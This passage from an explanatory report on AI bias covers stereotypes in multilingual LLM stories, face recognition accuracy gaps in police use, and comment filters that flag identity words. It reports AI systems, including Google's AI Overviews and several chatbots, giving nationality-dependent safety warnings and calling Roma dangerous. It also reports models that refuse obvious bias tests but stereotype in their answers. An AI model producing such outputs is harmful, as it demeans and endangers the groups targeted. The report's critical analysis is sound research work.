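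Stories in French, Italian and Dutch shared many of their harmful associations, and those in Spanish and Portuguese overlapped to a lesser degree. Dutch is a Germanic language, while French and Italian are Romance languages, so a common region explains the overlap among these three better than common grammar or vocabulary.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether models favor the majority of a language's speakers over minorities when writing in that language. For each language, they listed majority identities and protected minorities, then compared the number of harmful associations about each group in that language with the number in other languages. Where the differences were significant, majorities mostly had fewer harmful associations in their own language, and minorities had more.

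Christians were an exception, attracting more harmful associations in the seven languages where they are the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers suggest that "Christian" in an English prompt often brings up a working-class Latin American immigrant, along with the stereotypes about such immigrants. If so, an association that the study records under religion is really about class and migration, and counting pairs of traits can't separate these from religion.

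Both the raters and the sample sizes limit these comparisons. The raters all lived in Britain and about 90% were white, so they may have missed insults that readers in Kyiv or Delhi would recognise. The counts for languages other than English are therefore probably too low. Each trait also has only 36 stories per model in each language, so an association that passes the test in two languages may well exist in a third but be slightly too weak to detect.

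### Whether shared training data are the source

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the 23 models. Le Jeune and colleagues infer that these associations probably came from shared pretraining data and similar alignment training. Companies train on much of the same public web text, and if each stereotype came only from one company's methods, the same ones would not recur in so many models.

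But other causes could produce the same overlap. The researchers' explanation includes alignment training, whose effects the study cannot separate from those of pretraining. A developer may also train its model on text written by another company's model, and the new model could pick up the same patterns. The measurement might also contribute, because the same three models read every story. If they tended to record a nurse as a woman when the story didn't specify the nurse's sex, that association would appear in the results for all 23 models that wrote stories. A manual check found few invented values in English and French, so this explanation is unlikely for those two languages.

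The differences between languages are arguably better evidence than the overlap that the stereotypes come from the training data. Le Jeune and colleagues describe the usual target of alignment training as broadly Western, and such training seems unlikely to teach a model one set of stereotypes in Hindi and another in Dutch, while text in those languages could. But the prompt language also changes where the story takes place. Characters in Hindi stories tend to be South Asian, and a model that sets a story in rural India may be drawing on what it learned about India from English text.

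The researchers found no clear relationship between the number of harmful associations in a language and the size of its training corpus. This is evidence against the idea that more text simply means more stereotypes. The training data could still be the source, because a small corpus can be as biased as a large one, and a sample of ten languages would reveal only a strong relationship.

The study did not change any training data, so its evidence for a cause is much weaker than that from Brunet and colleagues' retrained word embeddings. Running the same prompts on successive versions of an open model, as Vo and colleagues did with Olmo 3, would show whether the associations are present before alignment training. Editing the pretraining text, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would be even better.

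### How the task changes the answer

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. In one example, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin (a member of a high Indian caste) and a Chamar (a member of a low one) to lead a temple committee. But when given a sentence about a "pure and sacred" person with the caste left blank, the same model fills in Brahmin.

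Kumar and colleagues define the stereotype score as the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, so 0.5 means no preference. They state in their abstract that models counter stereotypes when the test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. Some results fit this well. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped scenario only 16% of the time when asked which of two was more plausible.

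The decision task doesn't fit the pattern of subtler tasks showing more bias. It asks outright which of two people should get a post or a resource. The models refused 16.1% of these prompts on average, but when they answered, they followed the stereotype 98% of the time. In sentence completion, a subtler task, they refused 9.7% of prompts and followed the stereotype in 81.5% of their answers. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, roughly 82% of the decisions were stereotyped, compared with 74% of the sentences. GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotyped choice in every decision it did not refuse, but in only 57% of its sentences.

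Alignment training seems to have taught these models to decline some obvious questions, but not to answer them fairly. The study shows convincingly that a test's format can change a model's score enormously. It gives less support to the claim that the obvious formats make models look good.

Models also refused negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to attach a negative description to a racial group, but 3.4% of those with a positive description. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that refuses to call Chamars polluted but calls Brahmins pure still conveys the caste hierarchy.

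Stereotyping was strongest for kinds of bias with few published tests, such as caste and accent, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers work on the biases that tests measure. The StereoTales ratings are consistent with this, since the models were strict about gender, which researchers have studied for years, and lenient about income and education. Neither study observed what developers did.

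### Advice that depended on nationality

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed something similar in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above search results. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the searches and reported the results on the news site Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", they got advice that anyone who felt unsafe should lock the door, move to a safe space and call the emergency services. The advice for an Indian was similar, but for a Briton it was to make a cup of tea.

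The story spread in France after a comedian compared two searches on video. Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, that the search about an Italian returned remarks on charm and animated conversation, while the search about an Algerian returned a question about whether the user felt in danger and a list of police numbers.

The results varied between searches. HuffPost searched about a Haitian and got a reply that nationality made no difference. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reports getting a warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", though other users reported warnings for other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, explains that results almost certainly vary with the time, the place and the user, and that the model's wording may also be partly random.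 Screenshots from angry users therefore can't establish how often each group received a warning. Measuring that would require repeating the same search many times for every nationality.

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "aren't what they should be", that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group", and that it was working on improvements. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes the post. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a newsletter item based on Futurism's report, Google blamed the word "alone", and a search about someone from Virginia Beach also produced a warning. A safety rule that reacts to "alone" would explain why the system gave warnings, but not why its response about a Briton was about tea instead.

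The French technology site Next put the question to three chatbots, and Hajdari summarises the results. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, to differing degrees, and all three described Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded this way to the statement alone, but Next had to rephrase it as a direct question to get comparable answers from ChatGPT and Claude.

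This makes it unlikely that a fault specific to Google's search product explains the whole pattern, but it doesn't identify the cause. A version of Gemini writes the overviews using web pages that the search engine finds, so a stereotype could come from those pages as well as from pretraining. Google gave that explanation for an earlier response in July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*. News reports mostly attributed the August answers to training data, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company could test it.

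By 26 August, HuffPost found that the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context. A change that quick almost certainly did not involve new pretraining data. Islam Channel quotes a later overview that called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy, presumably because the search engine was now finding articles about it. The fix may have been narrow. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Google's overviews suggested a pleasant time with a Belarusian but recommended assessing the threat from an Avar, a member of a Caucasus people. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and is a weak source, so the report needs confirmation.

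### When the pattern is true

Some of the associations that the British raters called harmful are true on average. Disabled people are more likely to be poor, and women hold most administrative jobs in many countries. A model whose characters fit these patterns has arguably learned a fact, and it seems odd to call that a fault. Chien and Danks made a similar point about creditworthiness.

The separate question about real-world data bears on this objection because it let participants call a pattern both common and harmful. Someone who did so would be rejecting the idea that accuracy excuses a stereotype. But the answers about frequency are only beliefs. People who hold a stereotype will tend to think it is common, so a majority of "yes" answers can't show that a pattern is real. Census figures would be a better check for jobs and incomes.

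Lift can't show it either. If a group makes up 1% of a country's population and 3% of its high earners, its lift among high earners is 3. If a model gives that group 5% of all its characters and 15% of its rich ones, the lift in the stories is also 3, but the group's share of rich characters is five times its share of real high earners. Far too many of Docking and colleagues' invented patients were Black, which shows that such exaggeration happens.

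The objection is most persuasive for fiction that gets the proportions right. No single story can be accurate or inaccurate about a group, and a writer who always avoided the typical case would give a strange picture of the world. Engelmann and Susser reply that an accurate picture can still help keep a group subordinate. Their reply is somewhat persuasive here too, but it depends on how readers respond to such stories, which Le Jeune and colleagues did not measure.

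Even an accurate difference in crime rates between nationalities is a poor basis for advice about one person. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people of one nationality would attack somebody they were alone with, and 2 in 10,000 of another. A model might learn this difference from accurate crime reports. The second rate is double the first, but 9,998 out of 10,000 people in the second group would not attack, compared with 9,999 in the first. A model that suggests having tea with someone from the first group and calling the police about someone from the second is treating a difference of one person in 10,000 as the difference between safe and dangerous.

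An attack may be terrible enough to justify the warnings even at very low odds. If so, odds of 1 in 10,000 justify nearly as much caution as 2 in 10,000, and there should have been a warning about the Briton as well.

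## Face analysis and the people missing from face datasets

Some face analysis software estimates a person's sex or age from a photograph, and some checks whether two photographs show the same person. Developers train both kinds on large collections of faces, and the best-known public collections long consisted mostly of white men's faces. Researchers have measured gaps in accuracy between demographic groups many times, but they have much less evidence that missing faces cause these gaps, because companies seldom disclose their training data.

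### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two datasets that researchers used to test face software. They classified the people in each by a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government dataset meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin. In Adience, 86.2% of the 2,194 people did. Only 22 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

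Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Of these politicians, 46.4% had darker skin and 44.6% were women. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, each of which labelled a face male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that the products mislabelled, and the result for darker-skinned women when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018.

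| Product | All, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

The errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, so the overall average would have hidden the worst result, as would separate figures for men and women or for lighter and darker skin.

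The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product still mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is a good check, but it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent for them.

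The audit does not establish why the products failed, because IJB-A and Adience were test collections and none of the three companies described its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not fully explain the failures, since it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the errors.

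Calling a woman a man is a representational harm even if it has no further consequences. More balanced data would not solve the whole problem, because the products offered only two labels and their makers did not explain whether the labels meant biological sex or gender identity. For some transgender people, it is therefore unclear what a correct answer would be.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. Being named in public probably pushed the first three companies to act, but nobody had tested the other two in 2017, so they may have improved too.

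Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training data, with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age, but it also announced changes to the classifier itself. The re-test can't separate the effects of the two, so the improvement isn't proof that better data fixed the problem.

### Matching faces and choosing a threshold

Many people cited Gender Shades as evidence against police face recognition, although it tested only gender classification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, and they are right that the two tasks work differently. A gender classifier chooses between labels fixed in advance. A face recognition program compares photographs of people who were usually not in its training data. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches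 a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person.

Suppose two photographs of the same woman get a similarity score of 0.93, while a photograph of her and one of a stranger get 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 gives the right answer for both pairs. At 0.8, the program also matches her to the stranger, which is a false positive. At 0.95, it fails to match the two photographs of her, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. When a program searches a whole database, it is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return a match.

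Most operators use one match threshold for everybody. If a network has learned too little about what distinguishes one Black woman from another, it will give photographs of different Black women higher similarity scores, and the system will wrongly match more of them.

Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans.

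Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern. Their false positive rates for East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than for white faces. Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces, so this result fits the explanation that under-representation caused the gap. It also counts against the idea that East Asian faces are harder to tell apart, or that the cameras were to blame, since every algorithm received the same photographs. The evidence is good but indirect, because Grother and colleagues did not see the training data or test causes, and a developer's country is only a rough proxy for its training data.

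A shortage of faces in the training data explains the results for women less well. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men with most algorithms and in most of the photograph collections, but developers in any country are unlikely to have lacked female faces as much as some lacked African faces.

NIST still publishes such comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. For the table there, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match, then compares the lowest and highest false positive rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. The page lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of the differences.

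### A police algorithm at five thresholds

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use an algorithm made by the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm, and the government published the tests in December 2025.

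NPL used this method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly film extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database, and the second column below gives the percentage that found the right person. It also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, and the remaining columns give the percentage that wrongly returned somebody.

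| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The exact ratio between the rates for white and Black volunteers is less certain, because the 0.04% figure has a standard error as large as itself and probably comes from the photographs of a single volunteer. The gap was still far too large to be due to chance.

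A false positive puts people in the database at risk, since the person in the search photograph isn't in it. Most of the wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as that person. A search for an unknown Black woman is therefore likely to return a different Black woman who was once in custody, and an officer may then treat her as a suspect.

The police had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later.

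It is unclear how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches, so the three-quarters fall in leads could mean that most of the earlier ones were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp, and correct matches from blurred security footage may score much lower. Police had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

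The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. Its own summary gives the chance of finding the right person at the police's setting as over 99%. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because the laboratory's tests reached that rate only in that range, where the gaps between groups were large. The same summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

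The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. In 2019, Idemia was one of a few developers whose database searches showed no detectable gaps in false positives between demographic groups when NIST tested them. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the replacement on the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one.

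Gaps appeared at other settings. A looser threshold let through 5% of false matches overall, with rates of 3.5% for white, 6.3% for Asian and 6.6% for Black volunteers, and 9.1% for Black women. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant and were much smaller than Cognitec's. At a very strict threshold, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

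This is a large improvement, but there are reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, and even with no errors in a group that small, the true share of Black women affected could be as high as 5%. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, which usually gives an algorithm more chances to find a lookalike. The older algorithm was also a poor standard of comparison. It dated from 2020, and Cognitec had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

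The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In August 2026, it pressed police forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). On 4 November, the Home Office announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

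A week later the police inspectorate published its own findings, which Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises from the Guardian's report. The algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that requires further enquiries, and some users had uploaded blurred photographs or pictures of several people. These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, because it had relied on trained staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

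Such mistakes have already led to wrongful arrests in the United States. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly involving people who were not white. In these cases, an error in how a system depicted someone led to an allocative harm, the loss of their liberty.

### How a group's error depends on its numbers

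If under-representation is the cause, a developer needs to know how much difference extra photographs would make. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error that a model makes on group g:

error on g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own examples increase. The second shrinks with any additional data, because some of what a model learns from one group helps with others. The last term, δ_g, is a floor that more data of this kind will not lower. The exponents p and q set how quickly the benefit of extra data diminishes, and all these values can differ between groups.

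Suppose a developer has a million photographs, of which 990,000 show group A and 10,000 show group B. For both groups let σ² be 400, τ² be 1,000 and δ be 1, with errors in percentage points, and let both exponents be ½, so that the formula divides by square roots. The errors are

A: 400/995 + 1,000/1,000 + 1 ≈ 2.4%

B: 400/100 + 1,000/1,000 + 1 = 6%

If the developer adds another million photographs of A, B's error falls only to about 5.7%. Adding 30,000 photographs of B instead lowers it to about 4%. A developer who collects more of whatever is available, most of it showing A, will therefore spend a lot for little improvement on B.

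The formula also implies that leaving a small group at its natural share of the data can be a mistake even for a developer who cares only about average error. Suppose 95% of users belong to group A and 5% to group B, the constants are the same for both groups, and the budget allows a fixed number of photographs. Average error is lowest when about 12% of the photographs come from group B, more than twice its share of users, because an extra photograph reduces error more for the group with fewer photographs.

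Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to several datasets, including skin lesion images and book reviews, but not to face recognition. The constants above are invented. To find real ones, a developer would have to train the model on different mixtures, and those constants may not hold far beyond the sizes tried.

### Balanced training sets that left a gap

If σ_g or δ_g is higher for one group, the formula predicts a gap in error even when n_g is the same for all groups. Several experiments with faces have found such gaps.

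In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained a face-matching network 42 times with seven different ratios of men to women. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make the network equally accurate for both. The accuracy gap was smallest with a mixture that contained more men than women, but that mixture did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

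In *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020), Albiero and Bowyer looked for other causes. Women's hairstyles cover more of the face on average. When the researchers compared photographs with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had more false negatives than men. They also found that pictures of two different women tend to resemble each other more than pictures of two different men, which might explain the false positives. If so, NIST's finding about women has an explanation that doesn't involve missing data, although resemblance partly depends on how the researchers measure it.

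Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) reported in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* that training only on African faces produced less racial bias than training on a balanced set. This result challenges the general recommendation to balance datasets. However, a smaller accuracy gap between racial groups isn't always an improvement, since a model can also narrow the gap by getting worse at white faces.

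A network's design also affects how fair it is. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley and colleagues (2023) kept the training data fixed and searched through different network designs and training settings. Some of the networks they found were more accurate and fairer than standard ones. This is consistent with Bell and Sagun's experiment, in which a network did worse on the harder of two equally large sets of pictures. Balancing the data also doesn't stop a model from using a person's group as a shortcut, as some chest X-ray models do.

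These findings don't rule out training data as a cause. The Chinese algorithms' results are difficult to explain without it, and a system will almost certainly be less accurate for a group that is nearly absent from its training data. But the experiments show that a developer who has balanced the number of faces from each group still has to measure the difference in accuracy between groups.

### The dispute over PULSE

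In June 2020 somebody gave a heavily pixelated picture of Barack Obama to a tool called PULSE, and it returned the face of a white man. The picture spread widely, and two prominent researchers argued in public about why this had happened.

PULSE, which a team at Duke University built, uses StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces, to search for a face that would look like the input when shrunk to the same few pixels. Many different faces would fit, so the one PULSE returns is not a recovery of the original photograph. What StyleGAN learned from its training photographs largely determines which faces PULSE can find.

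Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. He wrote that the tool's training photographs showed mostly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who then worked at Google, replied that biased datasets don't explain all the harms of machine learning, and that many scholars had already explained why. LeCun answered that he had meant only this case.

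LeCun was probably right about Senegal, but the data are only part of the explanation. Suppose 70 of every 100 faces that fit a blurred picture are white. A tool that chose one of them at random would return a white face 70% of the time, while a tool that always chose the most typical face might do so nearly every time. The second tool's rule for choosing enlarges the skew in its data, which is called bias amplification. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* that choosing at random in this way keeps the proportions in line with the data. PULSE searches among faces that StyleGAN treats as typical, so its design plausibly made the skew worse.

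The police tests support Gebru's wider point about who builds such systems and how people use them. When NPL kept the same algorithm but changed the mix of people in the search photographs from equal numbers to the mix in arrest records, the share of Black women among the top false candidates fell from 37% to 9%, while the share of white men rose from 4% to 29%. Whom the police search for can affect who comes under suspicion more than the algorithm's bias does.

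### Faces collected without consent

Two attempts to fix under-representation in face datasets mistreated the people they were supposed to help. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, intended to help researchers make face software fairer. NBC News found that IBM had not told the people in the pictures. The same year, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had offered five-dollar gift cards for face scans and had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta.

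More careful research has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Buolamwini and Gebru chose parliamentarians because they are public figures whose portraits governments post under permissive licences, but those licences do not mean the parliamentarians agreed to be studied. The 401 volunteers in the police tests gave informed consent, but they were compared with a database of custody photographs of about 116,000 other people, who had no opportunity to volunteer. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors later found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

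Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to show that a company could make a better dataset. It appeared in *Nature* in November 2025 and contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, obtained their consent and lets them withdraw. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to guess gender from faces.

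The details let the researchers look for gaps in accuracy and their causes. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. This fits Albiero and Bowyer's result and suggests that even a dataset with equal numbers of men and women may contain too few examples of each hairstyle.

The benchmark also revealed stereotypes in models that answer questions about pictures. When asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, some models described the person as a sex worker, a drug dealer or a thief, and did so more often for some ancestries and pronouns than for others. When asked what crime a person had committed, they gave toxic answers more often about people with African or Asian ancestry or darker skin. The crime question presumes guilt, so it measures how a model responds to a bad prompt,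 not how often users would see such an answer.

Sony intended FHIBE for testing, and it is far too small to train a modern face recognition system. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection that Microsoft gathered from the web and withdrew in 2019, had about ten million pictures, roughly a thousand times as many. Asking and paying people for that many pictures would be expensive, and a company that did so would have to compete with others that had used people's pictures without asking or paying.

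## Comment filters that learned to treat identity words as abuse

More than half of the comments containing the word "gay" in the data used to train early abuse filters were abusive. The filters gave high abuse scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers who found this skew also changed the data and measured the effect, so the evidence that the data caused the error is unusually direct.

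### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Suppose a filter learns from 100,000 comments, and human raters have labelled 10% of them abusive. A certain identity word appears in 1,000 of the comments, and the raters have labelled 60% of those abusive. The odds of abuse are the abusive share divided by the harmless share:

all comments: 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111

comments with the word: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

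The word alone therefore multiplies the odds of abuse by 1.5 / 0.111, or 13.5. In a long comment, the other words can outweigh it. In "I am gay", the other two words barely change the estimate, which stays near 60%. A filter that removes every comment above 50% removes this one.

Flagging these comments is consistent with the filter's training, which minimises average error. If the filter had to treat all 1,000 comments alike, it would make 400 errors by flagging them and 600 by passing them. Flagging harms the people who wrote the 400 harmless comments, many of whom presumably belong to the group.

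Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a filter trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. "Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "feminist" and "atheist" were almost equally common in both.

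The filter was a neural network that could in principle use context, but its training data had so few harmless comments containing these words that training barely penalised it for ignoring context. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made the filter even more likely to flag a short sentence such as "I am gay".

### What adding harmless text did

To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences and filled the blanks with different identity words. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am ___", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity word, so any difference between their scores must come from that word.

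To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the words with the most skewed use. In the invented example, the word appears in 600 abusive comments and 400 harmless ones, so the developer would have to find another 5,000 harmless comments to bring the abusive share down to 10%. Such comments were rare, which was the original problem, so Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles instead. They balanced the passages by length as well as by word. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless.

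They compared three versions of the filter, training each ten times. One learned from the original comments, one from the comments and the chosen passages, and one from the comments and 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. For each identity word t, they calculated the false positive rate FPR_t, the share of harmless template sentences that the filter flagged, and added up its distance from the overall rate:

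unevenness = sum over all words t of |FPR − FPR_t|

The chosen passages reduced this sum by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%, so the improvement came from the added text's words rather than its length. The chosen passages also reduced the corresponding sum for toxic sentences that the filter missed by 16%.

This is as direct as Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment with edited pretraining text, and it has the advantage of a control group. The repair left more than two-thirds of the unevenness in place and required someone to list the affected words beforehand. A filter can also handle short template sentences well but still misjudge real comments.

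An ordinary test would have missed both the fault and the improvement. On a general sample of comments, the chance that the filter scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after.

Dixon and colleagues also point out that the effect on people depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, gay users can no longer say they are gay. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. The score wrongly marks an identity as an insult in both cases, even though the second use doesn't silence anyone.

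### Raters and African American English

In the Wikipedia case the labels were mostly sound, and the problem was which comments contained the identity word. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a fault in the labels themselves. The study examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowd workers had rated for abuse. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

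Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The one trained on the first collection flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second collection's "abusive" label, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. When Sap and colleagues applied the first classifier to tweets by people who had reported their own race, it flagged tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people.

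The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Raters labeled most tweets in that collection "offensive", especially those in African American English, so a classifier that flags nearly everything in the dialect will usually match their labels. An evaluation that reports only accuracy can therefore miss this fault, even if it breaks the results down by dialect. It needs to count harmless tweets that the classifier flags separately from offensive tweets that it misses.

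These correlations alone can't show that the raters were wrong, because tweets in one dialect might really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of raters. One group saw only the tweet, one was also told its dialect, and one was asked to consider the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of those in African American English could offend somebody, compared with 33.1% for raters told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. The share that raters found offensive themselves fell significantly only when they were asked to consider race, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

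The experiment shows that raters' ignorance of context affects the labels. It doesn't show that the lower ratings are correct, since about 75% of the raters were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't retrain a classifier on the new ratings, so it is a reasonable but untested inference that better labels would make the filter fairer.

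The two faults need different repairs. Dixon and colleagues could add harmless text because nobody doubted that it was harmless. Adding more tweets in African American English, rated the same way, would only give the model more bad labels, as in Suresh and Guttag's résumé example. The damage can also spread beyond comment sections, because developers use similar classifiers to remove text from language models' training data.

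### Blond men in a face dataset

Spurious correlations of this kind are common enough that researchers study them with standard test problems. In the best-known one that involves people, a model must decide whether a person in a photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, has blond hair. A wrong answer does little harm, but the task is useful because every picture also has a gender label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a training set of 162,770 pictures, which divides as follows.

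| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24.2% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2.0% |

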